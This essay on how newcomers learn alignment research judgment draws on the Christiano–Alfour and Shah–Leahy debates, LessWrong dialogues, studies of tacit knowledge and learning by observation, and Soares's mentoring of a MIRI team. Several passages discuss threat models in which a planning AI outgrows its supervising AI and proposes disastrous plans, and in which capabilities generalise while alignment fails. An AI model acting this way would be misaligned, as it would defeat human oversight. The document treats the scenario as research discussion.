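### A crux with thirty minutes left

*Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* records a conversation between Christiano and Alfour on 11 December 2022. Christiano began by saying he had a vague sense that Alfour was very pessimistic but didn't really know why.

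Christiano and Alfour started by forecasting how much AI investment would go to alignment. Christiano expected 5–50%, and Alfour expected 1–5%. Christiano suspected that Alfour wouldn't count most of the same spending as real alignment work, in which case arguing about percentages was pointless. He suggested they discuss something that he considered useful and Alfour might not, such as using AI assistants to help people supervise AI. Alfour agreed that the percentages were a poor proxy.

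In the simplest version of Christiano's proposal, a planning AI suggests actions and a supervising AI helps people judge them. People then reward the planner for actions whose consequences they expect to like. Alfour replied with a story in which the supervisor can judge plans that extend up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid bad plans on that timescale. Then the planner becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous, and the supervisor lets it through.

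Christiano thought the "magic" was in the step where the planner gains its new ability. He asked how that would happen, and promised to explain why the supervisor could gain the same ability in the same way. Alfour suggested that the planner might go online, find ten learning techniques, and discover that only the tenth worked. Christiano answered that the supervisor could use the tenth technique too. They then realized they had been picturing different designs. Alfour didn't see how the supervisor would learn from the planner's experiments. Christiano meant a single network with two outputs, so everything the planner learned from would also train the supervisor.

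Alfour's main worry was that an AI will use notes, tools and other systems, so more and more of the thinking will happen outside the part that people trained. He compared this to human culture, since he thought people had come to pursue quite different things as they acquired writing, states and markets. Christiano replied that someone who worried, before writing was invented, that it would change what people value could reasonably have left the problem to later generations, who would have a long time to deal with it. AI culture would change much faster, he argued, but AI systems would also get better at solving such problems much faster. Alfour therefore needed a reason to expect the problem to grow faster than the ability to solve it.

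Alfour said this was where he had been heading and that it felt like a crux he wanted to explore, but they had only 30 minutes left. Christiano restated the crux and showed how several of Alfour's earlier objections might follow from it, and Alfour agreed. Alfour thought they had too little time to go further, so they talked about whether AI companies would slow down if they saw signs of danger. They did not pursue the other unresolved points because Christiano thought many of them depended on the crux. The series contains no second conversation between them.

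Christiano's question about the planner is easy to reuse. When someone argues that a more capable AI will defeat a safety method, a student can usefully ask how the AI becomes more capable and why the safety method doesn't improve for the same reason. The student doesn't need a rival theory to ask a mentor this, because they are only asking for a missing step in the argument.

Shah and Leahy also ran out of time. Leahy put the chance of AI disempowering humanity at 90%, and Shah thought it less likely than not, yet Shah kept agreeing with the steps of Leahy's argument. The moderator, Akash Wasil, remarked on how similar their models of the problem looked. They found a clearer difference near the end, while discussing a language model that sometimes writes "lilac" when it should write "violet". Leahy wanted a technique that would ensure the right word even in cases nobody checks. Shah thought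 a better test of today's methods was whether people could correct a model that was able to behave well but didn't. Leahy called this a crux and said he would like to discuss it more.

Both conversations suggest that two hours is enough time to find a crux but not to make much progress on it. Tyre's preference for at least four hours therefore seems sensible, though two conversations are a small sample.

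### Dialogues on LessWrong

LessWrong's version didn't need an organiser. Any user could open a shared page, invite one or more people and publish the result. Participants could see what the others were typing, so one person could start drafting a reply before another had finished. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) describes this as having the advantages of interrupting while still letting the other person complete their thought. Participants couldn't change each other's words without permission.

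The team hoped that people would find it easier to explain their views to one particular person than to write for everybody, and that readers would get the nuance they normally only overhear. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong recommended that participants type at the same time, publish after three or four substantial exchanges, and continue afterwards. This would keep dialogues from growing enormous and show participants whether anyone was interested. He also pointed out that many people would only make time for the conversation if it might be published.

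LessWrong had run about ten dialogues by the time it announced the feature. They included Thomas Kwa's account of working at MIRI and an interview with Joseph Bloom about choosing alignment over biology and what many aspiring researchers get wrong. In both, the other participants mainly prompted one person to describe their experience. Such accounts are useful to newcomers, but they aren't sustained technical disagreements like the one between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

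*New LessWrong feature* introduced a matching tool for dialogues. Its builders suspected there was a "dialogue overhang" of important conversations that weren't happening because nobody had arranged them. The tool showed users whose writing they had upvoted most over the past 18 months, how often they agreed with each person, and what that person usually commented on. Users could secretly tick anyone they would like to talk to. If two people ticked each other, the tool prompted both for topics and format, then opened a dialogue with some suggestions.

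Secret ticks spare people the embarrassment of an obvious rejection. But one user wrote that they would never message their top matches, who were all much more knowledgeable, for fear of distracting them from useful alignment research. A beginner who thinks like this never asks an expert who might have said yes. The expert probably wouldn't find the beginner either, because the list favoured people whose posts the expert had already upvoted.

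Another user was happy to talk to almost anyone who brought a topic, but had no reason to tick anybody. Someone else suggested choosing a topic first and a partner second. That might have suited beginners better, since they can offer an interesting question before they have a reputation. Habryka offered to set aside five to ten hours for a dialogue, but the offer was for people who had written well-received posts or done other things he had heard about.

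The few available figures suggest modest use. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports 558 responses to an unofficial survey of LessWrong users. Only 20% of those respondents said they knew how to make a dialogue, although the team had promoted the feature heavily, according to *In the 2024 LessWrong survey*, a prediction market about the following year's survey. That would be about 110 people, some of whom had presumably never made one. Jacob, who led the work on matching, created markets on how many dialogues would score more than 200 karma. Karma is based on readers' votes, so it shows whether they liked a dialogue but doesn't measure whether either participant learned anything.

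It is unclear how much people still use the feature. By March 2024, LessWrong had moved the button for starting a dialogue from the main menu to users' profiles. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, from March 2026, is mostly about AI assistants that can edit drafts and leave comments, and about labelling AI-written text. It doesn't mention dialogues. LessWrong may well have kept them, but they no longer seem to be a priority.

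### Interviews and summaries

Recorded interviews with transcripts now do much of what these projects set out to do. The format was already in use about three months after Ngo and Yudkowsky's first session, when Filan (2021) published an interview with Christiano about how AI could become dangerous and what Christiano thought of ways to reduce the risk.

In 2026, Robert Wiblin of the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours interviewed Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Wiblin introduces Shah as disagreeing with most people in AI safety, who think AI will probably end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's without a massive effort to prevent it. Shah sees no particularly compelling argument that this happens by default.

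Shah also described a practical difficulty with making models safer. A company has to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), run it on a single system, and satisfy perhaps 100 different constraints. Changing the training process to improve safety will affect how well the model meets the other constraints, in ways nobody anticipated. A newcomer could spend months on a safety method without learning this, and probably wouldn't learn it from a debate about hypothetical superintelligence.

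Shah had defended a similar view against Leahy in 2022. He said there was a strong reason to expect better supervision of AI because people were trying to achieve it. Leahy replied that people try many things and fail, and that only about 200 people were working on the problem. An interviewer can raise the same objection, but usually has no rival theory to defend and wants the guest to give a clear account. Readers of an interview therefore learn more easily what a researcher thinks, but see less of how the view stands up to someone who rejects it.

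Interviews probably lasted because they are easier for the participants. The host finds the guests, prepares the questions and arranges the transcript, and employers are used to interviews. Shah's interview also shows that a senior employee of a large AI company can still disagree publicly with much of the field.

Writing a summary is another low-effort alternative. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* sets out the premises that Soares and the writer shared, where they disagreed, a hypothetical training process they used to make Soares's view more concrete, and some possible cruxes. The writer changed their mind somewhat but still ended up less worried than Soares. Summaries are much quicker to read than transcripts, but they leave out most of the wrong turns, such as Alfour and Christiano picturing different supervisors, and those may be what a learner most needs to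 see.

### The price of disagreeing in public

Conjecture found that its discussions took a lot of time to organise and conduct, although the participants and moderators enjoyed them. LessWrong users disagreed about the effort involved. One said that every dialogue they had done took substantially less time than almost any of their posts. Another found it slow to work out a partner's beliefs from their writing. The effort may depend on how far apart the two people's views are at the start, in which case the most valuable disagreements would take the most work. Transcripts also take a long time to read, and Conjecture put a summary at the top of each of its own.

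Conjecture gave three reasons for publishing anyway. People who state their beliefs in public make small commitments, so it is harder for them to take inconsistent positions later. Commenters can point out mistakes. And public arguments accumulate, so the next people to have them can start further along.

The second reason has the best support, because a commenter's question led Conjecture to correct its account of who had refused to take part. The first reason holds only if people make definite claims. Christiano's forecast of 5–50% is on record, but nobody can score it without agreeing on what counts as alignment spending, a problem he noticed at the time. As for the third, Christiano thought his disagreement with Alfour might be worth addressing publicly, and someone else could take it up from the transcript. That is an advantage over a private conversation, where only the two of them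 would have known the crux.

These benefits go mostly to readers, while the speakers bear the risk. One LessWrong commenter later said they had hesitated at least once to state their true beliefs in public because they pictured Conjecture putting the quote on the side of a truck. People may be less candid with a host who also campaigns on the subject.

Publishing a dialogue is riskier for junior researchers. Alfour admitted to Christiano several times that he was confused, and the conversation improved each time. But Alfour was speaking for the organisation that ran the project, and Christiano had no power over his job. A student who did the same would leave a permanent record of their confusion for future employers and grant-makers to read.

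A veto over publication helps less than it seems to, because a student may find it hard to refuse a mentor who asks to publish. It would be safer to assume the conversation will stay private and let only the student suggest publishing it. LessWrong's tool allowed this, and Habryka used it for some conversations he never meant to publish.

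## Learning research judgment by reading transcripts

Few beginners will get two hours with Christiano or Yudkowsky, but anyone can read a conversation between them. A beginner can easily learn from a transcript what an expert thinks of a particular proposal, but it is less clear whether reading it helps the beginner judge proposals the expert never discussed.

### What people know but can't say

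The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that he knew how to ride a bicycle but couldn't say how he kept his balance. He explained this by arguing that people can describe what they are attending to, but often don't know what they rely on to attend to it. For example, a fluent reader relies on the letters to attend to the meaning of a sentence, and loses the meaning by staring at the letters. Similarly, a mentor attends to a student's proposal and relies on memories of many earlier ones.

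Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". This could mean that some knowledge can't be put into words, or only that people don't put it into words until prompted. If prompting is enough, an opponent's questions might bring some of that knowledge into a transcript.

A transcript can contain an expert's conclusions, their reasons, and signs of what they habitually notice and check first. For example, Yudkowsky told Ngo that alignment research was a poor first use for a powerful AI and gave his reasons, but he didn't spell out the habit behind them. He considered how much people would have to trust the AI before using it this way, and whether a less demanding plan would do, rather than whether the AI would be clever enough to do the research. A reader who picks up this habit can use it on other proposals, even if they reject his conclusion about this one.

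Experts sometimes describe their own habits. In the first session of Ngo and Yudkowsky, for example, Yudkowsky mentioned looking for steps that others don't realise are hard. But these descriptions are often incomplete, and sometimes wrong.

### How much experts leave out

Gaps in experts' explanations are easier to measure in surgery than in research, because an operation has steps to count. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, and five had instruments and visual aids. The tenth, chosen at random, was given a cognitive task analysis, a structured interview that tries to draw out all the knowledge an expert uses in a task. The surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out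 nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a description that was about 70% more complete and accurate, but only one surgeon was interviewed, so the difference may partly reflect how well that surgeon explains things.

For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three expert surgeons teaching how to open an emergency airway through the neck, then checked the lessons against a list of 46 steps that three other surgeons had helped draw up. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the background knowledge and 73% of the decisions. In a later interview, they described about 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 with prompting.

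So the experts could put much of the missing knowledge into words when somebody asked the right questions. They still left out about a third of the steps, though some of these may be steps that an expert skips or does differently. Interviews of this kind also seem to improve teaching. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which instruction based on them had a large effect, about 0.87 standard deviations.

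Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, studied how researchers with different amounts of experience explained their own thinking as they designed a simulated experiment and analysed the data. The explanations were "largely inaccurate". Inaccurate statements were more common when the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the problem, and conceptual alignment research consists largely of abstract thinking. A mentor's sincere advice on how to choose problems may therefore not describe what the mentor does. Students can check that advice against a record of the mentor at work.

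### What thinking aloud captures

Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while solving problems. Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) explains when to trust the resulting reports. In their model, people can report whatever is in short-term memory. If they say what they are already attending to, the report is fairly reliable and hardly affects their thinking. If someone asks them for reasons or for details they wouldn't normally notice, they may have to infer an answer, which can change how they think.

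One of the studies that Ericsson and Simon review shows the advantage of recording people's thoughts as they work. People thought aloud while solving block puzzles, and sometimes had insights that seemed sudden, but the researcher could always find the steps that led to them. A solver who described the experience a week later would probably have remembered only the insight.

Think-aloud records also miss a lot. People report practised, automatic steps less often, and tend to fall silent when a task is demanding. When they recognise something immediately, there are no intermediate steps to report. A senior researcher's quick sense that a proposal is bad may be this kind of recognition. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice to rely on such a record for what it contains and not for what it omits.

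The 2021 conversations are even further from a record of someone thinking aloud. Yudkowsky was explaining himself in public to someone who disagreed, and he sometimes took several minutes to reply. He was also typing, and Ericsson and Simon mention a creativity test in which writing ideas down, rather than saying them, was linked to evaluation and censorship.

Ngo's questions worked a little like an interviewer's prompts to a surgeon. Sometimes they drew out a principle that Yudkowsky hadn't stated, and sometimes, as with consequentialism, Yudkowsky struggled to explain what he meant. Recording an experienced researcher thinking aloud about a proposal they had never seen would probably be a better way to learn what they notice.

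### Watching somebody else learn

Education researchers have tested whether people can learn from a conversation they took no part in. In *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively* (2008), Chi, Roy and Hausmann found that students who watched physics tutoring videos in pairs learned as much as the students being tutored. An early report of the work, Chi and Roy's *Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively* (2006), gives the scores. An experienced instructor tutored ten students, one at a time, on three mechanics problems. Ten pairs each watched one recording while working on the same problems. Other students worked in pairs from a text, watched a recording alone or studied the text alone.

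| How students learned | Score on deeper questions, adjusted for earlier knowledge |
|---|---|
| Tutored individually | 62.1% |
| Watched tutoring in pairs | 59.5% |
| Worked in pairs from a text | 50.9% |
| Watched tutoring alone | 43.5% |
| Studied a text alone | 41.1% |

Someone reading a transcript alone is most like the students who watched the tape alone, and on average those students did hardly better than the ones who studied a text. But the solitary watchers who often did things like pause the tape or write on the blackboard scored 54.2%, while the passive ones scored 37.7%. Chi and Roy didn't assign anyone to be active, so the active students may just have been keener. In an earlier pilot, though, people who explained things to themselves while overhearing a lesson on assembling a radio kit did as well as the person being taught.

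In 2014, Kasia Muldner, Rachel Lam and Michelene Chi compared learning from watching tutoring with learning from watching lectures. Five tutors, four of them inexperienced, each tutored college students individually on diffusion and recorded lectures on the same material. Forty other students filled in a workbook while watching in pairs, with half watching tutoring and half watching lectures. On 11 questions about applying the ideas to new situations, those who watched tutoring improved by about one standard deviation, similar to the tutored students. Those who watched lectures showed no clear improvement, even though the lectures covered more of the relevant concepts.

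In *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017) went back to the recordings of the watching pairs to find out why. Pairs who watched tutoring worked out an average of 16.7 of the 22 workbook answers themselves and copied the rest, while pairs who watched lectures worked out 10.9. The pairs watching tutoring also discussed the video student's statements more than twice as often as the tutor's. They made substantive comments more often on problems where that student made a mistake (8.4, against 5.3 on the others), and more often just after a mistake than just before it.

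Chi and colleagues suggest that seeing someone struggle makes viewers try harder. However, the number of mistakes in a video didn't predict how much its viewers learned, though a comparison of only ten pairs could easily have missed a real effect. Experiments that vary the struggle have had mixed results. In a 1987 study, children learned subtraction better from watching a struggling pupil than a proficient one. In a 1998 study of adults learning logic, the advantage was small and could have been due to chance.

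Younger students also benefited less from dialogue. In *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone*, Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues (2011) showed 65 eighth-graders a video of either a tutoring session or a lecture on diffusion. They measured how much of the possible improvement each student made, so going from 20% to 60% counts the same as going from 80% to 90%. Students who watched in pairs made 21% of the possible improvement, and those who watched alone made 5.5%. Tutoring beat the lecture only on questions the videos answered explicitly, by 39% to 24%. On questions that required further inferences, students learned almost nothing from either video.

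Research judgment consists largely of such inferences, so those results suggest that beginners may need to know a good deal already before they can learn more from a transcript than the points it makes explicitly. The experiments are better evidence that it helps to work on the problem while watching, ideally with a partner, than that dialogue is always the best thing to watch.

### Predicting the next reply

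One way to read actively is to cover the next reply and predict it. Neel Nanda's 2025 advice to guess a mentor's answer before hearing it works just as well on a transcript, and takes none of the mentor's time.

The first 2021 session has a suitable exchange near the start. A reader can stop at 11:14, where Ngo suggests discussing an AI that would make progress on alignment faster than humans can, and write down what Yudkowsky will say and why, with a credence in that prediction. The prediction has to be specific enough that it could be wrong, so "he will be pessimistic" is too vague.

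In his next two messages, Yudkowsky says that the plan needs extreme levels of alignment, and that anyone who could carry it out should do something less demanding first. He would rather use a superintelligence only to engineer tiny machines. He considers that lethally dangerous too, but less so than having it write AI code and model human psychology.

Before comparing a prediction with Yudkowsky's reply, it helps to summarise what he said without guessing which point matters most to him. In a note at the top of the transcript, he asks people to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". After the comparison, the reader can work out why the prediction was wrong.

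| Prediction | Why it missed | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| He will say there is no hurry, because people can solve alignment themselves | Missing fact: he has just said that the first groups may have only three months to two years before others catch up | Find his reasons for the estimate and decide whether to believe it |
| He will say an AI couldn't do the research well enough | Missing concept: he compares plans by how much people must trust the AI before trying them | Explain the idea without his vocabulary and apply it to another proposal |
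| He will prefer this to the tiny machines, because research only produces text | Different weighting: the reader thought about the danger but ranked it lower | Write down the reason for the lower ranking and what would change it |

It can be hard to tell whether a reader lacks a concept that Yudkowsky has or just weighs it differently. A useful test is whether the reader had thought of Yudkowsky's point before uncovering it. If they had but thought it unimportant, they weighed it differently, and they may be right. Ngo also disagreed about weight when he replied that solving intellectual problems seemed less dangerous than acting in the world.

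Readers who already know that exchange can start from this reply, at 11:17, where Ngo also asks what makes the work so dangerous and guesses that it would be hard to oversee. Yudkowsky answers that everything an AI outputs has effects in the world, whatever people call the task. He thinks a task is dangerous when it makes a powerful mind think about subjects where harmful strategies are easy to find. He expects any workable solution to consist mostly of keeping the AI away from those subjects. Ngo's guess is a useful benchmark because a reader who also guessed "oversight" missed Yudkowsky's answer in the same way a well-informed researcher did.

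After predicting several replies, the reader should try a proposal with no reply to check against. With debate, for example, they could ask what people would have to trust the debaters with, and whether a less capable system would be enough. If they can't make progress without a transcript, they have probably learned little more than how Yudkowsky talks.

### Whether readers learn judgment or a voice

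Readers of transcripts may learn to imitate research judgment without acquiring it. In *The Vicarious Learner*, McKendree, Dineen and colleagues propose that people can absorb a discipline's patterns of language by observing dialogue. This helps newcomers join in, but it also lets them say "dangerous regime" at the right moments without being able to tell which of two plans is more dangerous. Members of the junior team that Nate Soares later mentored at MIRI learned to predict his objections, but accurate predictions don't rule out imitation.

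Predicting two researchers who disagree, such as Christiano and Yudkowsky, partly protects a reader from simply adopting the views of either. The reader can't accept both of their conflicting answers to the same question, so they need a reason to prefer one, or a view of their own. They should write down their view before reading either reply.

The experts may also be wrong. The tutors in the diffusion experiment first had to pass a test on diffusion, and there is no such test for claims about superintelligence. Readers also can't easily check Yudkowsky's argument to Ngo that people who don't understand what proving theorems has in common with manipulating humans will think the two abilities are more separate than they are. Yudkowsky thought Ngo could recognise this bias without knowing the details. He may be right, but a reader who adjusts their credence because of this argument is deferring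 to him.

Readers can learn a useful habit from a researcher whose conclusions are wrong. For example, asking how much a plan relies on people trusting an AI is sensible even for someone who expects the answer to be reassuring. But habits can also mislead. A researcher who always looks for the step others have underestimated will often find one, and may seldom notice when a problem is easier than it looks.

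Readers also have nobody to correct them. In public notes on the MIRI conversations, one reader listed the topics and likely cruxes of one discussion, but complained that Ngo rarely stated his own opinions, which made it hard to see where his questions came from. The same reader had to go back through a separate document by Ngo to piece together his case for optimism, and still wasn't sure of having understood it. Reconstructing an argument like this is probably good practice, but Ngo could have said in a minute whether the reconstruction was right.

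The length of the transcripts is easier to deal with, because this exercise doesn't require reading all of them. The full set is nearly 200,000 words, which would take over 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The tutoring videos in the diffusion experiment lasted about 25 minutes, and a reader could make several careful predictions in that time.

Two readers can do the exercise together, predicting separately and then comparing their predictions, which would suit a programme built on peer teaching like AFFINE. They will still share some blind spots, so it makes sense to take two or three of their most puzzling wrong predictions to a mentor. If the mentor disagrees with Yudkowsky, the students hear how a second expert weighs the considerations. It is also easier for a student to say "I don't see why Yudkowsky believes this" than "I don't see why you believe this".

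## Nate Soares's mentoring of a junior team at MIRI, 2022–2023

Nate Soares mentored a small team of junior researchers between September 2022 and September 2023. They could ask him about MIRI's reasoning directly, which might help someone who can't follow it from a transcript. Soares had moderated the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky and was MIRI's executive director for most of that year. By Thomas Kwa's count, he spent over 200 hours talking with the team.

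The dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues is the fullest public account of mentoring in conceptual alignment research. Kwa wrote most of the early part, and three teammates then added their views, partly to correct his. Soares saw it only afterwards and replied after skimming it. Kwa and two of the others thought the team's research had achieved little, but they disagreed about why and about how much they had learned.

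### A reluctant mentor

As Soares remembers it, the mentoring began when Vivek Hebbar showed him some attempts to think concretely about the "sharp left turn". This is Soares's name for the idea that an AI's abilities may start to work in many new situations where its alignment fails, making it dangerous. Soares wasn't convinced by Hebbar's arguments but thought they were more concrete than most. Hebbar asked Soares to mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to give them money but reluctant to give them much time, and they settled on "intermittent personal attention", with some sadness on both sides.

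Soares mentored the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. He had planned to work only with Hebbar, who would have a budget to hire other people. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* (2023), a thread of comments on the dialogue, he explains that Hebbar's hires began joining their calls. Over some months, by his account, this turned into him sitting in a room and giving feedback on everyone's work. He and the team don't seem to have agreed on what his responsibilities to them were after this change.

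| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa start work |
| December 2022 | The team's first meetings in person |
| About January 2023 | James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen join from MATS |
| March 2023 | Kwa drops to quarter time, having realised that the project isn't producing enough concrete problems |
| May 2023 | Jeremy Gillen joins |
| June 2023 | Barnett feels that the team finally understands what Soares wants, and Hebbar starts on a direction he still likes |
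| September 2023 | The project ends |

The team's goal changed. They began by asking how various alignment proposals would fail, usually because of the sharp left turn, and how to get round the failures. They then tried to understand how Soares saw the problem, and ended up studying idealised versions of the goal-directed planning that Yudkowsky calls consequentialism. Barnett later got the impression that Soares thought this had been the goal from the beginning. Barnett doesn't remember it that way, and thinks they would have chosen better problems early on if somebody had told them this was the goal.

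Barnett guesses that Soares either was testing the team's research judgment by seeing whether they would find good directions themselves, or believed that telling people what to do doesn't go well. Barnett has some sympathy with the first reason, but thinks Soares should have told them it was a test. In response to the second, Barnett points out that people sometimes do what they are told.

### Months on problems the mentor didn't believe in

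Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems and asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two ideas. One was to solve Winograd schemas (sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to) with a program whose workings people can inspect. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer a style from one thing to another. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months, made little progress and went back for advice. Soares then explained that he wasn't very excited about either idea and had only meant that they might not be totally useless if Kwa was excited about them.

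Soares remembers telling Kwa much the same thing at the start. When Kwa proposed projects with small language models, Soares would say he didn't see how they would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he felt he could learn something. Soares was trying to teach a method of following one's own curiosity. He added that if he had seen a way to solve alignment with experiments like that, he would have been doing them.

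Kwa and Soares broadly agree about what Soares believed. Kwa had asked whether Soares recommended the idea, but Soares only gave permission to pursue it. A mentor can make this difference clear by giving a probability. "I'd say there's a 3% chance this teaches you anything about alignment" is hard to mistake for encouragement. It would also have helped to ask Soares whether he would spend a week of his own time on the idea.

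Others besides Kwa were affected. Barnett thinks the team often lost months on work that Soares didn't see as promising, and could have avoided it. The difficulty of alignment can't explain this part of the failure, because Soares already had the information they needed.

### A visibly unhappy mentor

When Soares thought somebody had misunderstood something or was taking the wrong approach, he became visibly distressed and sad. Kwa believes this "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him". Kwa disagreed with Soares about many things and guessed that Soares could persuade him on about a third of them. But he was afraid to raise them all, because he expected Soares to despair and stop talking to him. Because Kwa held back, Soares couldn't correct the mistakes Kwa would have given up, or find out whether Kwa was right about the rest.

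Kwa also found Soares hard to understand. Soares would state a surprising opinion about alignment as if it were obvious, without really explaining it, or he would use an odd analogy. Once he wanted to point out that an AI trained to have some safe property may not learn it well. He told Kwa that someone could train him to predict the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and he still couldn't beat grandmasters. The analogy makes sense once you know the point, but Kwa says it didn't help him see it.

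Barnett describes similar conversations in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*. Soares would assume the least intelligent version of a question and answer it with a long speech, and Barnett would feel stupid for asking. Barnett admits that the questions often turned out to be confused, but thinks this was to be expected, since part of the job was to work out which questions made sense. Barnett felt rough after the bad days and extremely relieved after the good ones. When they talked about anything other than alignment, Soares was often fun and kind.

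One member of the team, apparently Gillen, had a quite different experience and found Soares about as respectful as Kwa, but admitted being unusually compatible with Soares's style. Jacob Steinhardt, who has managed many researchers, said he could think of computer science professors with one or another of the traits Kwa described, but would strongly warn students against a professor who had them all. He was judging from written accounts and hadn't watched the meetings.

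Soares distinguishes the despair he felt with this team from the frustration he had shown in conversations with some other people. He thinks an onlooker would have seen him talking quietly, struggling for words and telling annoying parables, while giving the impression that he didn't expect any of it to work. He suggests that academics avoid this problem by convincing themselves or others that there is more hope than there is, which he isn't willing to do.

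That is difficult for an honest mentor. If Soares thought a direction was hopeless, the team needed to know. But sadness is a poor way to tell them, because it doesn't show which step went wrong or how sure the mentor is. The team had to guess what his sadness meant, and they learned to avoid causing it.

The team also received a written guide to communicating with Soares, but only after the December meetings, when they asked for tips and someone who knew him gave it to them. It listed his common failings and offered other ways to hold the conversation. Soares says nobody ever asked for one of the alternatives. He says he had more success lying on the floor in a funny hat while the other person stood, though he was describing his conversations in general. This plausibly works better than a document, because a junior researcher who wants to use the guide has to interrupt the head of the organisation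 and tell him that he is being difficult, while Soares can lie down without being asked.

### What the others learned

Gillen objected to the tone of Kwa's account. Gillen said he had learned more in about six months than at any other time, and particularly valued the last few months, when Soares pointed out where the team's research was going wrong and taught them to notice similar mistakes. Gillen still called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, and guessed that communication problems had slowed it by a factor of about two.

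Gillen also found it odd that Kwa complained about the lack of concrete problems, because much of what they were trying to learn was how to turn a vague confusion into a concrete problem. In one of Gillen's examples, Gillen wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal meant. The team tried giving the agent a Bayes net, which represents the world as a set of variables and the probabilities that connect them. The agent could then replace part of the net with a more detailed version, at least sometimes without changing the goal.

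Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix that, they had to let the agent think about how it would plan in future, so it needed a model of itself. They patched this fault, worked through the consequences on paper, then found and patched the next one. They never finished, but by running into these difficulties themselves, they came to see why earlier theorists had worked on how an agent can reason about minds more capable than its own. Gillen says the faults usually seemed small and easy to fix until they wrote down a tiny, very specific version of the problem.

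Kwa replied that people learn a skill best on problems they can solve at least half the time, and that the team succeeded less often than that. This seems right, and is compatible with Gillen's view that the skill was worth learning. According to Kwa, Soares taught researchers to find two conflicting intuitions, usually that something is possible and that it is impossible, and then examine them with philosophy, mathematics and concrete cases until the conflict goes away.

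They practised on free will, using the example of Asher, who drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve off it. Asher feels that swerving was possible, but if the universe is deterministic, Asher could not have swerved. To Kwa, this looked like a confusion about the word "could", not an exciting puzzle. He became more competent at the second step but never learned the first, which was finding a fruitful conflict, even with Soares available to question. That skill seems to be tacit knowledge. When his teammates shared their intuitions, he found them either dumb or inscrutable.

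Hebbar wrote only a short comment. He was still somewhat excited about the direction he had started on around the end of June, and said it definitely wouldn't have happened without Soares. He didn't feel short of concrete problems. His problem wasn't close to having a formal definition, but he had enough of a sense of its spirit to work on it. He added that a person can have this sense without being able to pass it on, which may describe Soares's difficulty with Kwa.

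Barnett's opinion fell between Kwa's and Gillen's. Barnett was disappointed by the results, but could now imagine being Soares and see why he would expect a particular proposal to break. Barnett credited most of this ability to the mentoring, was grateful for it, and would probably join the project again, but wasn't convinced that the learning had to be so unpleasant. Barnett was also stepping back to work out "what I actually believe". The year had taught Barnett to reproduce Soares's judgments, but Barnett still had to assess independently whether they were right.

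Similarly, Soares's original essay on the sharp left turn had once seemed vague and confusing to Kwa and now seemed perfectly natural, but he gave it less than an 80% chance of being basically true. He also thought he had a much better view of alignment than a year before, but he couldn't be sure how much of that was due to Soares, because the whole field had found more concrete research directions in the meantime.

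### Why Kwa's year looks worse

Temperament probably explains part of why Soares's mentoring suited some people better than others, as Hebbar says he is more comfortable than Kwa with open-ended problems. But timing matters too. Gillen joined in May, Barnett noticed the improvement around June, and Hebbar found his direction at the end of June. Kwa had gone down to quarter time in March, so he missed much of the period the others praise. He also says that Gillen and Hebbar had more meetings with Soares.

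Gillen also arrived after the others had learned how to talk to Soares and could pass on a warning. So Gillen may have had a better time because of temperament, the warning, or joining a team that was about to work out what its mentor wanted. Only one person joined that late, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

### Would weekly meetings have helped?

Kwa thought the schedule was bad for feedback and would have preferred a short meeting every week. Soares told Kwa he would find that more demanding.

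The team had enough total time with Soares but lacked regular contact. Two hundred hours over a year is nearly four hours a week, although the team had to share it, and fellows at ARC get at least one. Soares was away for five weeks of each six-week cycle, and when a question came up during his absence, the team waited two and a half weeks on average to ask him. Across the whole cycle, the average wait was about two weeks, compared with half a week under weekly meetings. They also had a text channel, but it was less useful. Someone who started on a mistaken approach just after a visit could pursue it for five weeks before Soares had a chance to object.

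But the schedule can't explain all of the lost time. The gaps between visits lasted about five weeks, and Barnett says the team lost multiple months at a time. So they must have gone through at least one visit, with around twenty hours of conversation, without learning that Soares thought the work was unpromising. Barnett didn't feel they knew what he wanted until June, after probably six or seven visits.

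More frequent meetings would probably have limited the damage, since Soares would have seen the team's work each week and might eventually have said something. Each conversation would also have mattered less. Someone who gets one week in six with a mentor has a strong reason not to upset him on the Monday. But short meetings might have been worse for problems like Gillen's, where the team had to work through several repairs to see the difficulty. Nobody tried combining the two, but my guess is that fifteen minutes a week to ask "is this still worth doing?", with a few longer visits for working together, might have given them most of the benefit of both.

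### Secrecy and the critic who came late

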